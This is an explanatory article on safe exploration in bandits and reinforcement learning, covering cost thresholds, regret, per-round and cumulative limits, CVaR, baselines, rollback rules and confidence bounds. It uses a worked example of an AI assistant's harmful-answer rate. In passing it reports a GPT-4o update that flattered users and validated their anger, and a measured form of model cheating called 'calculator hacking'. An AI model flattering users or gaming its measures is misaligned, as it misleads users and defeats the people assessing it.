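# Safe exploration with constrained bandits and safe reinforcement learning

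## Background: learning from live trials under a safety limit

Safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn by trial without doing unacceptable harm. A system explores when it takes an action whose result it cannot yet predict well, to find out whether that action works better than its usual one. For example, a website explores when it shows some visitors a new page, a clinic when it gives some patients a new dose, and a robot when it tries a new way of walking. Any of these trials can do harm before anyone learns from it.

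The mathematics of learning from live trials is older than AI. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson and to the design of medical trials that would yield useful data with the least harm to patients. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) included safe exploration in a short list of research problems for AI safety, though the topic already had a sizeable literature. A follow-up, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), defines the problem as limiting the harm caused by the learning process itself. Its main example is self-driving car companies, which use data from cars already on the road to tune their algorithms.

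### Why a learner must take risks

A learner usually sees only the result of the action it took. If a news site shows a reader one headline, it finds out whether the reader clicks on that headline, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. A site that always shows the headline with the best record so far may never find a better one, but each reader who gets an untested headline may get a worse one. The learner therefore has to divide its actions between gaining information and using the information it has, which is called the explore-exploit problem.

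Standard exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, as Amodei and colleagues point out. Under the "epsilon-greedy" rule, the learner mostly takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. Another family of methods treats every untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise. A bad action may only lose points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Amodei and colleagues add that consistently following a bad policy could do more harm than taking scattered random actions. Engineers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it is too low, but this works only when there are few ways to fail and the designers know all of them beforehand.

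Learning offline in simulation removes some risk, but it cannot replace all live trials. At Nubank, a digital bank, engineers screen customer-service agents in simulated conversations before any customer meets them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that this screening caught failed calls to software tools, but the simulation uses artificial responses in place of any tool that changes the bank's systems, so the behaviour of the real back end remains untested. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in live use, but they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called "calculator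 hacking" and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Even a forecast accurate to within a factor of two cannot distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%.

Some firms train their models on what real users do, without simulating users at all. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, takes this approach and argues that simulated users always introduce modelling error. It produces a new version of its model every five hours.

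### An assistant with a better but untested variant

A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, given the situation. The baseline policy is already in use, and the operator knows or assumes it is safe. A variant is a new policy on trial. Reward is the quantity the operator wants to maximise. Cost is a separate quantity that measures harm, and the threshold τ is the highest cost the operator will accept.

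Take an AI assistant with the following figures.

| Quantity | Value | Harmful answers per day at full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 a day | – |
| Baseline's harm rate | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| Threshold (τ) | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Slack (threshold minus baseline) | 0.5 percentage points | 500 |
| Variant's harm rate | unknown | unknown |

The variant gives more helpful answers, which is why the operator wants it. Suppose its true harm rate is 4%. One day at full traffic then produces 4,000 harmful answers instead of 1,000. A trial on 1,000 requests produces about 40 instead of 10, which is far less harm, but also far less evidence. If reviewers find 12 harmful answers among 1,000, the measured rate is 1.2% and looks fine. Yet a variant with a true rate of exactly 1.5% would show 12 or fewer about one time in four, and a variant at 2% would still do so about 4% of the time. (The example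 assumes that the reviewers judge every answer correctly, which real reviewers do not.)

Safety is kept separate from reward because, if harm were simply subtracted from reward, enough helpfulness could offset any amount of harm. For example, if one harmful answer cancels five helpful ones, a variant that harms 3% of users, twice the threshold, still beats the baseline as long as it gives more than 10 additional helpful answers per 100. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives further reasons for the separation: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even in training, and no smooth numerical penalty may capture it.

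### Regret, bandits and Markov decision processes

Caution has a price too, and the usual measure of it is regret: the reward lost during learning compared with the best permitted policy. In the basic case without a safety limit, Slivkins writes regret after T rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(a_t) the average reward of the action taken in round t. Suppose the assistant's variant turns out to be safe, at 1.2%, and makes 5 more answers in every 100 helpful. An operator who sends it only 1% of a day's requests forgoes 5% of the other 99,000, or 4,950 helpful answers. That is the day's regret.

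Now suppose the variant's harm rate is 2% and the threshold applies to each policy separately, so the best permitted policy is the baseline. An operator who ignores the threshold and sends everything to the variant collects 5,000 more helpful answers than the baseline would, which makes the regret negative. Low regret is therefore not evidence of safety, and violations need to be counted separately. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, accordingly define regret together with the condition that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning.

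A bandit is the simplest model of learning by trial. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the model imagines a gambler facing several that look identical but pay differently. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees its reward, and the pull doesn't affect later rounds. The news site fits this model if each headline is an arm and each reader comes only once, and the assistant fits it if each request is independent of the others.

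A bandit learner's regret depends on how it explores. It can try every arm a fixed number of times and then stay with the winner. More trials reduce the chance of choosing the wrong arm but lose more reward on worse arms along the way, and the best compromise gives regret that grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds. Alternatively, the learner can keep all arms in play and drop each one as soon as the data show, with a margin for error, that another is better. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the first method loses 10,000 units of reward and the second loses 1,000.

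These results assume that the harm from any single mistake is limited. Slivkins's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no mistake can lose more than 1. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all of the theory assumes in this or some other way that a learner can recover from any error. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what happens otherwise. One action has unlimited benefit and the other has unlimited harm, and the learner can only guess which is which. Every method of safe exploration must therefore start from some prior knowledge, most often a baseline or fallback action known to be safe. Even that may not be enough. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation the learner meets is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero, because it cannot safely find out where acting would be beneficial.

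A Markov decision process models choices that affect later situations. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each next state, and a reward at each step. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for such a process through experience. Suppose the body clears half of a drug each day, and more than 18 mg in the body is harmful. With a daily dose of 10 mg, the amount in the body after each dose is 10, 15, 17.5 and then 18.75 mg, so the fourth dose exceeds the limit even though a single dose is well below it. A safe policy therefore has to take into account the state, which here is the amount already in the body. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a limit on the expected total cost. Choosing the assistant's replies in a long conversation is a problem of this kind, because one piece of advice alters what the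 user does and asks next.

### The common loop

Most safe exploration methods follow the same cycle. The operator sets a limit, uses data to bound the harm each candidate could cause, restricts trials to what the bound allows, runs a trial, observes the results, and then expands or stops it.

Setting a safety limit requires a way to measure the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to everyone. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no deployment test for this behaviour, and that its live trial lacked the signals to show it in enough detail. The trial therefore had a reward but no adequate measure of the relevant harm. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but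 the company relied on the positive numbers.

To bound the rate of harmful answers, the learner replaces the measured 1.2% with an upper confidence bound, which the true rate exceeds only with a small stated probability. It may then use only policies whose bound is within the limit. At the start, however, there are no live data on the variant from which to compute a bound. If the 1.5% limit applies to the whole service over a day, the operator can use the slack between the baseline's rate and the limit to begin collecting data. Out of 100,000 requests, the operator can send 500 to the variant even if every answer is harmful, because the baseline's 99,500 requests yield about 995 harmful answers and the total of 1,495 is still within the 1,500 allowed. The operator can also use data from the baseline. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reweights records of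 a safe policy's actions by how much more or less often the new policy would take them, and uses the result to set how far the new policy may depart from the safe one.

Live trials usually move in stages from observing to acting. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), engineers at the game platform Roblox first ran a new search model as a shadow deployment on live traffic for a week to check its speed and reliability. They then let one component affect what users saw in a four-day test, with 10% of traffic in the treatment group and 10% in the control group. Plays that began from a search rose by 0.34% per user, and the engineers plan to introduce the remaining components in later stages.

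Good results in one trial can justify bolder exploration in the next. In the recommender method of *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), policies that clear the safety threshold by a wide margin allow stronger exploration in later deployments, and two to five deployments can be enough. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a cycle in which a larger safe zone lets the learner collect data that reduce its uncertainty, and lower uncertainty enlarges the safe zone, until neither can improve. This cycle may end before the learner finds the best policy, because an excellent action may lie outside the final zone, where no permitted trial would reveal it.

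Stopping also takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for its full rollback. For an assistant at full traffic with a 4% harm rate, a day's delay means up to 3,000 more harmful answers than the baseline would have given.

### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

Testing the final policy does not measure the harm done while learning it. Two operators may finish with the same policy, at a harm rate of 1.2%, after doing very different amounts of damage. Suppose one expanded the trial in small steps, while the other ran a variant with a 4% harm rate on all traffic for five days before correcting it, producing 20,000 harmful answers where the baseline would have produced 5,000.

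Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning aim only at the end result. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that these algorithms may take many unsafe actions before they settle. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three methods on tasks with obstacles to avoid. A primal-dual method, which penalises cost and adjusts the penalty during training, broke the constraint heavily during training, whether the penalty started at 0 or at 4. The other two methods stayed safe. One of them was constrained policy optimisation, whose good record on these tasks is encouraging, although Wachi and colleagues count it among the methods that usually have no safety guarantee during learning.

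Learning from a fixed set of past data avoids harmful trials during training, but the policy may still cause harm after release because live conditions may differ from the data. When Wachi and colleagues gave policies trained this way a target for total cost, some exceeded it and others were more cautious than necessary. They propose learning the policy offline and then adjusting only a few of its settings in live use, with a safety check on each adjustment.

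For some systems the distinction hardly applies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that as long as a learner is unsure how its environment responds, every interaction is a form of exploration and may fail. A coding model with a new version every five hours never reaches a final policy that anyone would have time to certify.

### What a probabilistic guarantee means

No finite amount of data can prove that a variant's harm rate is below 1.5%, so the guarantees come with a failure probability, written δ. Wendl and colleagues prove that their method keeps expected cost within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and the entire learning process were repeated many times from the start, the limit would hold in every episode of at least 95% of the runs. The 5% is separate from the share of harmful answers, which the threshold limits. A trial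 that stays within the threshold may still produce 1,500 harmful answers a day. δ also does not measure how far over the limit a failed run would go.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether δ applies to each learning step or to the whole run. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the learner tries is safe, where T is the number of learning steps. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 90% if δ is 0.0001, but it falls to zero, which guarantees nothing, if δ is 0.001.

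All such statements depend on assumptions. The proof by Wendl and colleagues requires random disturbances of a particular form, an environment that changes smoothly and no faster than a known rate, a fallback policy that is in fact safe, and a learned model whose error margins contain the true values. Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, which for the assistant would mean that next month's requests resemble this month's. Live traffic does not always stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it, although changes to the models' standing instructions may account for part of that. If an assumption fails, the 95% may no longer hold, and the figure itself would not show this.

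## How a safety threshold is written down

An operator who wants at most 1.5% of an assistant's answers to be harmful must also decide what counts as harm, whether the limit applies to each day or to the whole trial, whether it protects every group of users or only the average user, whether to compare the variant with a fixed figure or with the baseline, how often the variant may exceed the limit, and what to do when it does. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a constraint in reinforcement learning alone.

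The measure of harm is often crude. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated running tasks in which each step counts as 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, so slight speeding counts as much as extreme speeding. Counting harmful answers has the same weakness, since a rude reply and a dangerous drug dose each add one. The operator can weight harms by severity or give each kind its own threshold. With a single weighted sum, a drop in rude replies can offset a rise in dangerous doses. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting several constraints and judging a learner by the one it has broken most.

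### Limits on each day and limits on the total

Write c_t for the cost in round t, where a round may be a request, a day or an episode (one complete run of a task). A limit on the expected cost per round is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \tau \quad \text{for every round } t,$$

and a limit on the cumulative cost over T rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le \tau T.$$

A learner that meets the per-round limit also meets the cumulative one, but a learner can meet the cumulative limit and still break the per-round one. Suppose both limits are 1.5%, each day is a round, and the assistant's harm rate alternates between 0.5% and 2.3% from day to day, averaging 1.4%. Over 30 days at 100,000 requests a day, the assistant gives 42,000 harmful answers, 3,000 fewer than the cumulative limit allows, but it exceeds the daily limit by 800 on each of 15 days.

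A cumulative limit restricts only the total across all rounds. It suits a resource such as a battery or an advertising budget, because whatever the learner saves in one round can be used later. It suits harm to people less well, because a careful answer on Wednesday does nothing for the user who received a harmful one on Tuesday. A learner also tends to make its worst mistakes early, when it knows least, so a cumulative limit can let it harm its first users and still meet the limit by acting more safely later.

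Many guarantees in the research literature permit exactly this. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that all earlier regret bounds for primal-dual algorithms, the leading methods for constrained Markov decision processes, let a violation in one round cancel against slack in another. Such a bound covers the final policy, a mixture of those tried along the way, but gives no assurance about the learning period. Some researchers therefore add up only the excesses:

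$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[c_t] - \tau\}.$$

A round below the threshold now contributes zero instead of a negative amount. On this measure, the alternating month has a violation of 12,000 harmful answers, whereas its ordinary sum is 3,000 below the limit. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that, with this measure, a learner cannot use later safe episodes to make up for large early violations.

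In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) trace the cancellation of violations by safe rounds to the way common algorithms penalise cost. The penalty rises after a violation and falls after a round with slack, so after a run of safe rounds it is small and the learner can exceed the cost limit. Their own algorithm recalculates the penalty each round from the current cost estimates. The penalty is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it is just large enough to bring the estimated cost back within the limit, subject to a cap. In tests choosing among controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, the algorithm's total violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two older kinds of method, with similar or lower regret.

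They count regret in the same one-sided way, treating negative regret as zero. A policy can earn more reward than the best permitted policy only by exceeding the limit, as the assistant with a 2% harm rate did when its regret was negative. Counting such rounds as zero keeps them from offsetting rounds in which the learner did badly.

Bollini and colleagues' "soft" setting counts only positive violations but still allows them. Their algorithm for this setting keeps the total violation to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, or about 1,000 units over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average excess per round shrinks towards zero, but any particular round may still exceed the limit. In their "hard" setting, the learner must satisfy every constraint in every round with high probability.

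### From expected cost to actual outcomes

Even a limit that holds in every round may concern only the expected cost, which is an average over everything that could happen in that round. A patient experiences one outcome. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore put the limit on the realised cost C_t, the harm that actually occurs:

$$\mathbb{P}(C_t \le \tau) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

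They have in mind cases such as drug doses, where a larger dose makes the outcome both worse on average and harder to predict. In their model, the cost equals a dose scale g, between 0 and 1, multiplied by the sum of the patient's mean cost at full dose, μ, and random noise. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation κ. They then prove that a dose is safe in the above sense if

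$$g\left(\mu + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

Suppose μ is 1, κ is 0.2, τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.01. A rule on expected cost does not account for the noise and allows a dose scale of 0.8/1 = 0.80. At that dose the mean cost equals the threshold, so about half of such patients exceed it if the noise is symmetric. Under the realised-cost rule, the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 3.03 = 1.61, and the largest dose scale is 0.8/1.61, or about 0.50. The benefit also scales with the dose in this model, so the expected benefit is 38% lower than under the expected-cost rule.

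Part of that loss comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the clinic knew the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, it could raise the dose scale to about 0.55 and still keep 99% of outcomes below the threshold. At a dose scale of 0.50, only about 0.1% of outcomes would exceed the threshold.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits expected cost, using ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. Their algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, and the other did so in 13% to 24%. As they acknowledge, the other algorithm had a weaker constraint, so the gap reflects the difference in constraints more than the quality of the algorithms. They did not have a large medical dataset, so they also ran their method on NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, treating the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature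 as the cost. For this test they fitted a linear model to about half of the records and treated it as the true model, so the test does not show how well the method performs when costs do not follow a linear model.

Here δ is the maximum allowed chance that noise pushes an outcome over the threshold in any one round. With δ at 1%, on average up to ten of 1,000 patients may exceed the threshold. A second failure probability covers the chance that the learner has misjudged the patient's mean cost.

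A small chance of harm per step can become a large one over a whole episode. A robot with a 0.1% chance of entering an unsafe state at each step, independently of the other steps, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. Researchers rarely solve problems in this form directly. Some limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never be higher than that number. This substitute is conservative. For the robot above, the expected number is 1, while the probability is 0.63.

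A limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold ignores how far over it the bad outcomes go. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes this into account by averaging the worst outcomes. For the worst share q of outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \le \tau,$$

where F_C^{-1}(u) is the cost that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. With q at 0.1 and 100 recorded episodes, it is simply the average of the ten most costly. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100. For the assistant whose harm rate alternates, the worst tenth of days average 2.3%, which breaks a 1.5% limit on CVaR.

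Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, so no policy was safe by this measure. Only one result clearly shows a policy meeting the budget on average while exceeding it in its worst episodes. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. All the other policies exceeded the budget on average too.

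Writing a stricter constraint does not make it achievable. Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of methods on a navigation task full of hazards. When they tightened the constraints, the reward fell to nearly zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two running tasks, several methods brought the cost in the worst tenth within budget and kept the reward high. They suggest that the outcome depends on whether episodes in the task can reliably be both safe and successful.

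### Limits relative to a baseline

An operator may not know what harm rate is acceptable in absolute terms, but may be confident that the current policy is acceptable. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use this as their starting point. Their learner knows an arm whose expected reward is at least b₀, and must choose arms whose expected reward μ(a_t) stays above a slightly lower threshold b:

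$$\mathbb{P}(\mu(a_t) \ge b) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad b < b_0.$$

The probability in this formula applies to the learner's choice of arm, which is based on limited data. It doesn't cover chance variation in individual outcomes, so a patient can still do badly on an arm that meets the constraint.

The cumulative version, which researchers call the conservative bandit constraint, lets the learner give up at most a fraction α of what the baseline would have earned so far:

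$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mu(a_k) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

again with probability at least 1 − δ. Khezeli and Bitar show that a learner who keeps every round above (1 − α)b₀, with failure probabilities that add up to no more than δ, meets this constraint too. A learner who meets only the cumulative constraint can save up. Suppose the baseline assistant gives 60 helpful answers per 100 requests and α is 5%. After ten days on the baseline, the operator could run a variant that gives only 30 helpful answers per 100 for a full day. The total over 11 days would be 630,000 helpful answers, just above the required 627,000. A per-round limit with the same α would rule out any policy that gives fewer than 57 per 100.

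*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the cumulative constraint to the reward actually received and requires it to hold with certainty. Its example is a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt and cannot accept even a small chance of falling short. The guarantee needs no δ because rewards are never negative and the learner knows the default arm's reward, so it can check in advance that even a reward of zero would keep the cumulative reward above the limit.

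Clinical trials use a related idea, the non-inferiority margin. Researchers fix in advance how much worse than the standard treatment a new one may be, and the new treatment passes only if the data rule out a larger difference. Suppose the assistant's operator sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points on the harm rate, then finds 12 harmful answers in 1,000 from the variant and 10 in 1,000 from the baseline. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the variant is safe. The sample is so small that the 95% upper confidence bound on the difference is about 1 point, so the variant fails. With 120 and 100 harmful answers in 10,000 each, the bound is about 0.44 points and the variant passes.

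A margin moves with the baseline. If requests become harder and the baseline's harm rate rises to 1.6%, the baseline itself fails a fixed threshold of 1.5%, while a margin of 0.5 points still allows a fair comparison. However, if each approved variant becomes the new baseline, four releases that each use the full margin raise the harm rate from 1% to 3%. The operator can prevent this drift by keeping the original baseline running on some traffic and measuring every variant against it.

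### Whether the threshold should be zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive thresholds in systems where any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They argue that there is no meaningful "acceptable" amount of such failure. In their view, a positive threshold confuses what the problem requires with a setting that engineers tune to make training work. The usual limit of 25 on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, which Tetteh and Fleming also use, illustrates this, since nothing about a robot's task makes 25 the right amount of harm. They would require instead that the probability of any cost at all be zero:

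$$\mathbb{P}(c_t > 0 \ \text{for some } t) = 0.$$

Wagner and colleagues raised the safety limit for existing algorithms from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms used the full allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened. These results show that algorithms respond to the limit they are given, and that loosening it may improve reward very little. On the harder tasks, no method in the study, including the one they propose, came close to eliminating violations, so the results do not show that a limit of zero is achievable.

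A zero threshold makes little sense when the baseline already does some harm. The assistant's baseline gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, so a threshold of zero would rule it out and leave turning the assistant off as the only option. The threshold would also rule out a variant with a harm rate of 0.6%, even though switching to it would prevent 400 harmful answers a day.

Safe exploration also needs slack, a gap between the threshold and a known safe option, for mathematical reasons. Khezeli and Bitar's learner can try arms near the baseline only if the threshold is below the baseline's known reward, and they describe the difference as an exploration budget. The hard setting of Bollini and colleagues requires a known strategy whose cost is strictly below every threshold, and the regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap. If costs cannot be negative and the threshold is zero, no such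 strategy exists and these guarantees do not apply. Wagner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. Their limit applies to the policy after release, and they do not cover safe exploration.

Much of the disagreement is about which costs are being limited. Wagner and colleagues accept positive thresholds for costs such as battery use, and few people would argue for allowing some robot collisions with people. An operator can set a threshold of zero for a short list of catastrophic actions, which it blocks outright, and a positive threshold for common, less serious harms. Wagner and colleagues' complaint about arbitrary numbers still applies to the positive thresholds. A baseline gives the operator a reason to choose 1.5% over 5%, but only if the baseline's own harm is acceptable.

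### Guardrails for groups of users

An average over users can hide violations just as an average over days can. Suppose 10% of the assistant's requests come from a group for whom 6% of answers are harmful, and the rate for everyone else is 0.9%. The overall rate is 1.41%, within the limit, while the group faces four times the threshold. A group guardrail sets a limit for each group separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \text{group } j] \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every group } j.$$

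Pandit and colleagues analyse an even finer version, in which the budget must hold in every context. A context is the information the learner has about the situation before it acts. Their basic model lets the best policy exceed the budget in some contexts if it stays below it in others. They prove that violation and regret grow no faster under the stricter requirement than in the basic model, even if an adversary picks the order in which contexts arrive.

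Group guardrails are limited by data. A group that sends 1% of requests has confidence bounds about ten times as wide as those for all requests. Checking more groups also leads to more false alarms. With 20 groups, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Some groups may already be above the threshold under the baseline. For those groups, a margin relative to their current harm rate is a more workable limit than a fixed 1.5%.

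### What happens after a breach

A safety threshold needs a rule for what happens when a policy crosses it. *AgentX* (2026) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou handles this in a system where AI agents propose, code and test changes to its recommendations. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch, so the rules for rejecting a change matter. Each change first goes to a small share of traffic for a minimum period, and the system halts the rollout if monitoring detects instability.

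After a live test, the system blocks a change if a guardrail metric has deteriorated severely. If the deterioration is moderate, the system sends the change to human reviewers, who may let it proceed if the benefit is large enough. Some metrics are only monitored and trigger neither response. Each part of the business, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own metrics and thresholds, and a few others apply everywhere.

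The system combines several business objectives into a single score and evaluates each change by that score, so it does not normally reject a change because one metric has fallen. This reduces false alarms from noisy metrics, but it also lets gains in one objective offset losses in another, which a separate safety limit is meant to prevent. That may be reasonable when the objectives are viewing time and sales, but for harmful answers an operator would want at least one threshold that applies regardless of gains elsewhere.

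The choice between automatic stopping and human review depends on how much harm delays and false alarms would cause. With the 4% variant, waiting eight hours for a reviewer means 1,000 extra harmful answers at full traffic, but only 10 in a trial on 1% of traffic. False alarms are common in small trials. A variant with a true harm rate of 1.2% has about a 15% chance of producing more than 15 harmful answers in a daily sample of 1,000, and roughly a 70% chance of doing so at least once in a week. If every such breach led to permanent rejection, the operator would discard most of its safe variants. An automatic pause followed by human review limits the harm during the wait and leaves the final decision to someone who can look at more data.

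## Bounding harm from data

A safety threshold applies to a policy's true cost, but an operator sees only a sample of outcomes. Suppose the assistant's operator approves any variant whose measured harm rate is 1.5% or less. With 1,000 requests, a variant whose true rate is 1.6% passes about 47% of the time. More data does not fully solve the problem, because for any sample size, some variants slightly above the threshold would pass almost half the time. Picking the variant with the lowest measured rate among many makes the problem worse, because that variant often ranks lowest by luck.

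A safety rule therefore requires U ≤ τ, where U is the upper confidence bound on the variant's cost. A variant whose true cost is above τ can pass only if that cost also exceeds U, so with δ at 5%, an unsafe variant passes at most 5% of the time. The rule also rejects some safe variants, and it rejects more of them when the bound is wider.

### Hoeffding's bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from a 1963 inequality by Hoeffding. It requires only that the costs are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out a derivation that also works for continuous monitoring. It starts from a fact about a single cost X with mean μ. For any number λ,

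$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\lambda(\mu - X) - \lambda^2/8\right)\right] \le 1.$$

If the costs are independent, the product of n such terms also has a mean of at most 1. With X̄_n as the average of the n costs, that product is

$$M_n = \exp\left(\lambda n(\mu - \bar X_n) - n\lambda^2/8\right).$$

A quantity that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, since otherwise its mean would be higher than 1. This is Markov's inequality. In general, M_n stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

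$$\mu < \bar X_n + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n), which gives Hoeffding's upper bound:

$$U_n = \bar X_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 12 of 1,000 answers are harmful and δ is 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound on the harm rate is 5.1%. To certify a rate below 1.5% when the measured rate is 1.2%, the operator needs a margin of 0.3 points, which requires about 166,000 requests.

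### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's bound is wide because it must hold for all costs between 0 and 1, including costs that are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Those have a standard deviation of 0.5. When 1.2% of answers are harmful, the standard deviation is only about 0.11. A bound can take advantage of this by estimating the variance from the data. A version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009 is

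$$U_n = \bar X_n + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V_n is the sample variance. The last term covers the risk that the sample makes the variance look too small. A normal approximation drops that term and uses the familiar formula X̄_n + 1.645√(V_n/n) for 95% confidence. The table shows how many requests each method needs if the measured rate is 1.2%. All four methods assume independent requests from a stable source.

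| Method | Requests needed | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 166,000 | Costs between 0 and 1 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 15,000 | Costs between 0 and 1 |
| Exact binomial calculation | 4,600 | Each answer is either harmful or not |
| Normal approximation | 3,600 | The sample average is close to normally distributed, and the measured variance is accurate |

In a trial on 1% of the assistant's traffic, 3,600 requests take four days and 166,000 take more than five months.

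The normal approximation is least reliable when harm is rare. If reviewers find no harmful answers in 1,000, the sample variance is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero. Yet a variant with a true harm rate of 0.3% would produce no harmful answers in 1,000 about 5% of the time. With 12 harmful answers in 1,000, the approximation gives an upper bound of 1.8% and the exact calculation gives 1.9%.

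An operator planning a trial needs more data than the table lists. If the true rate is 1.2%, the measured rate will be higher than that about half the time, so a trial of 3,600 requests has only about a 50% chance of certifying this safe variant. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 13,000 requests.

### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

These bounds hold for one look at a sample whose size the operator fixed in advance. In a live trial, people check the results repeatedly and act when they seem clear. Suppose a variant's true rate is exactly 1.5%, and the operator recalculates a 95% bound after each of ten equal batches of data and approves the variant the first time the bound falls below the threshold. The chance of approval rises from 5% with a single look to about 17%. With unlimited looks, approval becomes certain, because random variation in the measured rate will eventually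 push the bound below the threshold. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about ordinary significance tests.

Checking data repeatedly also causes false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical streams of data, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests wrongly reported a difference in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. Their sequential test never did. They built it after seeing developers at Netflix, where they work, repeatedly running tests meant to be run once, in order to catch faults early.

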